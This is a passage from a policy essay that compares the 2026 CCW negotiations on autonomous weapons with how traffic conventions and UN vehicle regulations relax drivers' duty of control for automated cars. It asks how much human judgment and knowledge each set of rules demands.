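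*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

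The final document gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The conference adopted nothing that requires commanders to know anything new. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

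### Why states disagree about a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary norms and argues that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. It has told the CCW since 2018 that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. If that is right, strict rules on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

Russia also argues that existing law is enough. Jurist reports that Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly told the conference that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

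Existing law does include a duty to find out. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are not civilian. This duty is stronger than any in the law of war crimes, but its drafters evidently expected attackers to have particular objectives in mind. A commander who launches a weapon to search for army lorries has no particular lorry to verify, and by the time the weapon finds one, the commander may have no way of looking at it. The American and Russian argument would be stronger if either country explained how the duty applies in that case.

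States that want a treaty similarly maintain that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the then-unfinished draft a "sufficient basis" for negotiations.

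The size of this group depends on how one counts. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its parties. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a weaker claim. The 163 votes at the UN were for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Even a firm supporter of a treaty may not have decided how much a commander should have to know, and Switzerland, Austria and Brazil were all willing to build on the chair's softened text of 3 September.

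The ICRC wants a binding treaty and has made the most specific proposals for what it should say. It accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions, which build on the limits it first proposed in 2021. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

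The other addition would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had included this limit. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon sent to attack the bus while it carries soldiers might strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians. If the weapon can attack only objects that are always military, the commander has less to keep checking. The limit would not protect bystanders, because it would not by itself rule out an attack on a military radar parked beside a hospital.

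On the third day of the conference, the ICRC warned states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It said afterwards that it regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

### How road rules came to release the driver

The traffic conventions originally assumed that a driver is always in charge. Under the 1949 Geneva Convention, drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles", and the 1968 Vienna Convention has nearly the same rule. A later amendment to the Vienna Convention requires drivers to minimise any activity other than driving.

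Governments have since loosened this duty for automated cars. Since 2016, the Vienna Convention has allowed systems that influence how a car drives if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Since 2022, a country has been able to treat the requirement for a driver as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with that country's law and any applicable international rules. The convention lets each country decide what the person inside must do.

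UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, in which the person is still driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on suitable roads and can prompt the person to take over. Germany's Road Traffic Act has had a section on such systems since 2017.

| Rule | Who it concerns | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1968 | The driver of an ordinary car | Be able to control the car at all times |
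| UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024 | The driver of a level 2 car | Keep watching the road and the system, and be ready to act without a prompt |
| UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 | The user of a level 3 car | Stay belted in the driver's seat and available to take over |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1b | The user of a level 3 car | Stay alert enough to respond to a request or to an obvious problem |

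The version of Regulation 171 that UN regulators adopted in 2024 requires the system to warn drivers who have looked away from the road for five seconds, and to escalate the warning if they do not respond. This should help with drivers who slowly lose interest. It would have done little in Tempe, where a single glance away from the road lasted about five seconds and ended just before the impact.

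Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the user is available, but not that they are paying attention to the road. The car must treat the user as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head. When the user needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and cuts off any entertainment on its own screens. If the user doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour can therefore count as available while knowing nothing about the traffic, and the ten seconds are meant to give them time to find out.

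German law explicitly allows the user to turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but the user must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive). They must take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when they should realise from obvious circumstances that the car can no longer use the system as intended. A burst tyre would presumably count as obvious. It is less clear whether a user who is lawfully reading email should notice that heavy rain has begun to hide the lane markings.

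Since 2021, Germany has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. The law therefore requires human judgment only when the vehicle sends a request, much as the American companies do with their remote staff.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, the person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Instead, a company has to take responsibility for the system and can face penalties if it drives badly. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general that would also put the burden on manufacturers, who would have to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful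 human driver.

### Does the difference in purpose justify the difference in rules?

The weapons texts require human judgment in every attack, at least on paper, while the road rules let the driver stop watching. The obvious justification is that a weapon is meant to do harm and a car is not. When a car works perfectly, nobody gets hurt and there is usually nothing left to judge, but even a weapon that works perfectly may kill someone, so somebody still has to decide whether the military advantage justifies the harm. Regulators can decide in advance that a car should not hit pedestrians, but not whether destroying a particular lorry will justify the risk to a bus behind it.

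There are also practical reasons. If a car's system cannot reliably interpret a situation, the car can usually stop, though this causes a delay. A weapon can hold its fire in the same circumstances, but an enemy who learns this will try to create them. Manufacturers can also test a car over millions of miles on the roads where people will use it, whereas an army may have little evidence of how a weapon behaves against an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

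These are good reasons to keep a person deciding whether to attack, but they are stronger in some cases than in others. Defending a ship against incoming missiles is more like emergency braking than like attacking a town, because there is one acceptable outcome and no time to think. Some driving decisions do involve a conflict between people's interests, such as how long to make a cyclist wait or how closely to pass. If the driver no longer makes those decisions, engineers and regulators have to make them beforehand.

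The contrast also shrinks at the moment harm occurs. On the American and Turkish readings, the judgment can come before launch. A commander whose munition has been circling for eleven hours may have complied with every weapons text and still know less about what is in front of it than the user of a level 3 car knows about the road ahead, because that user can look up from a book and has about ten seconds to see the road through the windscreen.

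If the purpose of weapons justifies asking more of people, it should also justify requiring them to know more, but the weapons texts are weakest on knowledge. Regulation 157 requires very little of the user, but an inspector can check all of it. Nobody can check a commander's "appropriate" judgment in the same way, and the CCW experts cut the words that would have obliged states to make the weapon predictable and explainable. When road regulators have required less knowledge of the driver, they have generally required more proof from the manufacturer. The CCW experts removed their references to design and development, so their text does not specify who must know the things a commander cannot know.
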